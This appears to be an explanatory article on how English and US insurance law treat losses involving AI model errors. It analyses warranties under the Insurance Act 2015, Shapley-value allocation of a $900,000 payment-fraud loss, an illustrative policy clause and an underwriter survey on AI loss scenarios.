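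Before the Insurance Act 2015, breach of a warranty permanently ended the insurer's liability from that moment, even if the breach was irrelevant to the loss. Under section 10, a breach now only suspends cover until the insured remedies it, where that is possible. Section 11 applies to warranties and other terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. The insurer cannot rely on a breach of such a term if the insured shows that, in the circumstances, the breach could not have made the loss any more likely.

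In an example from the official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* (2015), a building with the wrong type of window lock is flooded, and the insurer should pay because the lock could not have affected the flood. But the notes add that the test is not whether the breach caused or contributed to the loss, so an insured can lose a claim even if complying would have made no difference.

In the original payment case, section 11 does not help the processor, because skipping the call raised the chance of the loss from 2% to 80%. The result is less certain if the fraudster had taken over the supplier's telephone line, because the processor could argue that no call could have reduced the risk in those circumstances. The insurer could answer that call-backs generally reduce this kind of fraud and that the Act does not require it to prove this call would have worked.

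An operator might also make the call but forget to record it. Dias thought section 11 requires a court to consider the whole term, not just the part the insured breached. On that reading, if one clause required the processor to call and to record the call, the insurer could refuse the claim over the missing record, because complying with the whole clause reduces fraud. HSF Kramer's *First case on section 11 Insurance Act 2015* points out that this is hard to reconcile with another official note, under which a breach should matter only if it could have had some bearing on the risk. *Causation or correlation*, an academic article, argues that courts should not adopt the non-causal test at all.

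Section 11 does not apply to terms that define "the risk as a whole", such as a ban on using a vehicle commercially. An insurer might therefore try to avoid the section by describing the insured business as "services in which a person reviews every AI output", but a Singapore case on a capsized oil rig suggests that this might not work. According to Kennedys' *The Teras Lyza towage bet partially voids an otherwise recoverable claim*, the judge thought that a warranty about towing was not fundamental enough to define the risk as a whole, although he did not need to decide the point. The insurers later won on appeal on other grounds. A duty to review outputs also looks more like a precaution than a description of the business. Insurers can contract out of section 11 in business policies if the wording is clear enough, so a buyer should check for such wording.

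American rules on breach of warranty differ by state and type of insurance. In New York, a breach generally defeats a claim only if it materially increased the risk of the kind of loss claimed. In Nebraska, the breach must have existed at the time of the loss and contributed to it. Texas has a similar causal rule, but only for fire insurance on personal property.

The choice of law can therefore decide a claim. In *Great Lakes v Raiders Retreat*, a yacht ran aground and the insurer refused to pay because the owner had not kept up inspections of the yacht's fire-extinguishing equipment, though there was no fire. In 2024 the US Supreme Court upheld the policy's choice of New York law, whose usual protection does not extend to marine risks. The table shows how the rules might apply if the processor's policy made a recorded call a condition of cover.

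| What happened | England, section 11 | New York | Nebraska |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call; a call would have exposed the fraud | Claim fails | Claim fails | Claim fails |
| No call; the fraudster controlled the supplier's line | Uncertain | Claim probably fails | Claim probably succeeds |
| The operator called but made no record | Claim fails on Dias's approach | Claim probably succeeds | Claim probably succeeds |

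### Dividing the loss

All these rules cover either the whole loss or none of it. An allocation clause can instead divide a loss between covered and excluded causes. Directors' and officers' policies often require the insurer and the insured to use their best efforts to agree on a fair allocation. But those clauses mainly separate covered claims or people from uncovered ones, which is easier than dividing the loss from one bank transfer between a model and its operator.

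Suppose the processor's policy excludes "the share of any loss attributable to an AI model" and does not define the share. The table shows how results from earlier sections apply to the $900,000 loss.

| How the share is calculated | Excluded | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value; data, model and operator count separately | $285,000 | $615,000 |
| Shapley value; data and operator count as one party | $421,875 | $478,125 |
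| Shapley value weighted for fault: data 20%, model 30%, operator 50% | about $260,000 | about $640,000 |
| Probability of necessity compared with no model | $393,750 | $506,250 |
| Probability of necessity compared with a correct flag | $843,750 | $56,250 |

The clause must name the parties, the method and the baseline. Counting the data and the operator as one party would by itself reduce the processor's cover by $136,875.

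The processor would also have a reason to count the data and the operator separately when claiming from its insurer, because this reduces the model's excluded share. But it would want them to count as one party when claiming from the developer, because this increases the amount the developer owes. Fixing the list in the policy prevents an argument with the insurer, but doesn't bind the developer unless the supply contract contains the same list.

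### Records, experts and recovery from the developer

An allocation clause depends on evidence, so it should list the records each side must keep for a replay. Because the developer holds some of these records, the processor needs a right to them under the supply contract.

The penalty for losing a record should be limited. Section 11 protects the insured only where a term tends to reduce the risk of loss, and keeping logs for a later investigation arguably does not make fraud less likely. If log-keeping were a condition precedent, the processor could therefore lose all its cover because of one missing file, without protection from section 11. It would be fairer to let an expert draw conclusions against whoever should have kept the record.

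The policy should also name the expert, or a body that will appoint one, before there is a dispute. British professional indemnity policies often have a similar provision, under which a senior barrister advises whether the insured should contest a claim. The expert on a mixed loss would need to understand how people use the model as well as how it works.

After paying a claim, an insurer can usually pursue whoever else was responsible, a right called subrogation. The LMA survey mentions AI suppliers among the possible targets when a self-driving car injures a passenger. But the insurer takes over the insured's rights with all their limits. If the supply contract capped the developer's liability at $100,000, an insurer that had paid the full $900,000 could recover no more than $100,000 under that contract, even if a court attributed $285,000 of the loss to the model.

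An allocation clause moves part of this problem to the processor. If the policy paid $615,000, the processor would have to cover the other $285,000. Collecting the $100,000 from the developer would reduce its shortfall to $185,000, but if the insurer took that recovery first, the processor would still be short by the full $285,000. American courts often give priority to an insured that has not recovered its whole loss, but a policy can change this, so the clause should specify who is repaid first.

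### A specimen clause

The following clause is illustrative and does not come from any actual policy.

> 1. The Insurer will pay each Loss except the Model Share.
> 2. The only parties to a Loss are the data, the model and the operator. They count separately even if the Insured controls more than one of them.
> 3. The baseline for the data is a correct record. The baseline for the model is the output that most of the Reference Models listed in the Schedule would have given. The baseline for the operator is the Insured's written procedure.
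> 4. The Model Share is the model's Shapley value as a percentage of the three parties' total, based on how far meeting each baseline would have reduced the probability of the Loss.
> 5. The Insurer must prove the Model Share on the balance of probabilities. If it cannot, the Model Share is zero.
> 6. The Expert named in the Schedule will decide the Model Share, and may draw reasonable conclusions against a party that failed to keep a record listed in the Schedule.
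> 7. The Insurer may not refuse a claim because the operator breached the written procedure.
> 8. Any recovery from the developer goes first to the Insured, until the Insured has recovered its whole Loss.

In the original payment case, the insurer pays $615,000 under the clause if most of the reference models would have flagged the request. If most would have cleared it, the model did no worse than its competitors, so its share is zero and the insurer pays the full $900,000. The model's share is also close to zero if the operator released the money before reading the output. Without the seventh paragraph, a strict review condition elsewhere in the policy would defeat the claim before anyone calculated a share.

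The worst remaining gap in the clause is in the third paragraph, which lets the insured set its own standard for the operator. If the processor had no call-back rule, the operator would have met the baseline by doing nothing. The data and the model would then split the responsibility equally, and cover would fall to $450,000, which is $165,000 less than a processor would receive if it had a rule that everyone ignored. The insurer could prevent this by writing the required procedure into the schedule and checking that the processor enforced it.

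The fifth paragraph does not specify how to choose a figure from a range. Given the uncertainty described earlier, the model's share could be from about 25% to 33%, which means cover of about $600,000 to $674,000. The clause could require the expert to use the most likely value. The clause also does not work for an AI agent that releases payments without an operator, or for a pipeline with two models from different developers.

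Repeated losses would cause another dispute. If the same flaw let ten frauds through, the policy would need to specify whether they counted as one claim, with one deductible and one limit, or as ten separate claims. Francis-Pike and colleagues report that the LMA's study identifies this problem for AI errors in general.

For small losses, the experts could cost more than the amount in dispute. A fixed percentage would often be better. For example, the policy could cover 70% of any loss to which a wrong output contributed, which would give the processor $630,000. This would be less accurate for any one loss, but both sides could calculate the payout without an expert on Shapley values, and the insurer could set the premium accordingly.

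### What underwriters ask and what they do not know

Underwriters already ask about many of the facts these clauses depend on. Hopkins suggests asking who will check the output, what qualifications they have, what training users receive, and how contracts divide the risk and limit liability, but his specimen wording has no clause on human review, allocation or evidence. In the discussion published by Weaver and Sterba, insurance broker Dave Anderson adds questions about whether customers see the output, who built the model, and whether the business tests it, monitors it for bad outputs and can switch it off. He expects businesses with good answers to get better terms and often lower premiums.

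Insurers can also use those answers against the insured. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the cyber policy of an American electronics manufacturer. It alleged that the company had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than one proof of identity at login, to protect its systems. The company agreed to the cancellation. In the UK, the Insurance Act stops insurers from using a general declaration to turn every answer on a business application into a warranty, but they can still write a specific warranty into the policy. A processor should therefore state that staff "always" call suppliers only if its records show that they do.

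Insurers know much less about how often AI causes losses. Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026) describes a mid-2025 survey with 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. The survey offered 65 scenarios, but only four received enough answers to analyse. The LMA scored each of the four out of 5 for plausibility and for the size of the possible loss, then multiplied the two scores.

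| Scenario | Plausibility | Size of loss | Overall, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional's client wrong advice or service | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| An AI malfunction stops a business's computer systems | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| A self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| A company recalls a product that AI designed or made badly | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

The first scenario is closest to the payment case. Of those who answered, 58% thought such a loss could reach the full policy limit, yet 89% thought businesses' existing precautions were adequate. No scenario had more than 19 responses, so the 58% represents at most about 11 people. Respondents were also told to assume that the policy covered the loss, so their answers do not show how they would apply an exclusion or a review condition.

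Insurers often do not know whether a customer uses AI, and they collect little information about it when they sell a policy. They also lack claims data on how far AI contributed to losses. An underwriter who offered the processor a discount for enforcing call-backs would therefore have to estimate the size of the discount from experience with ordinary payment fraud.
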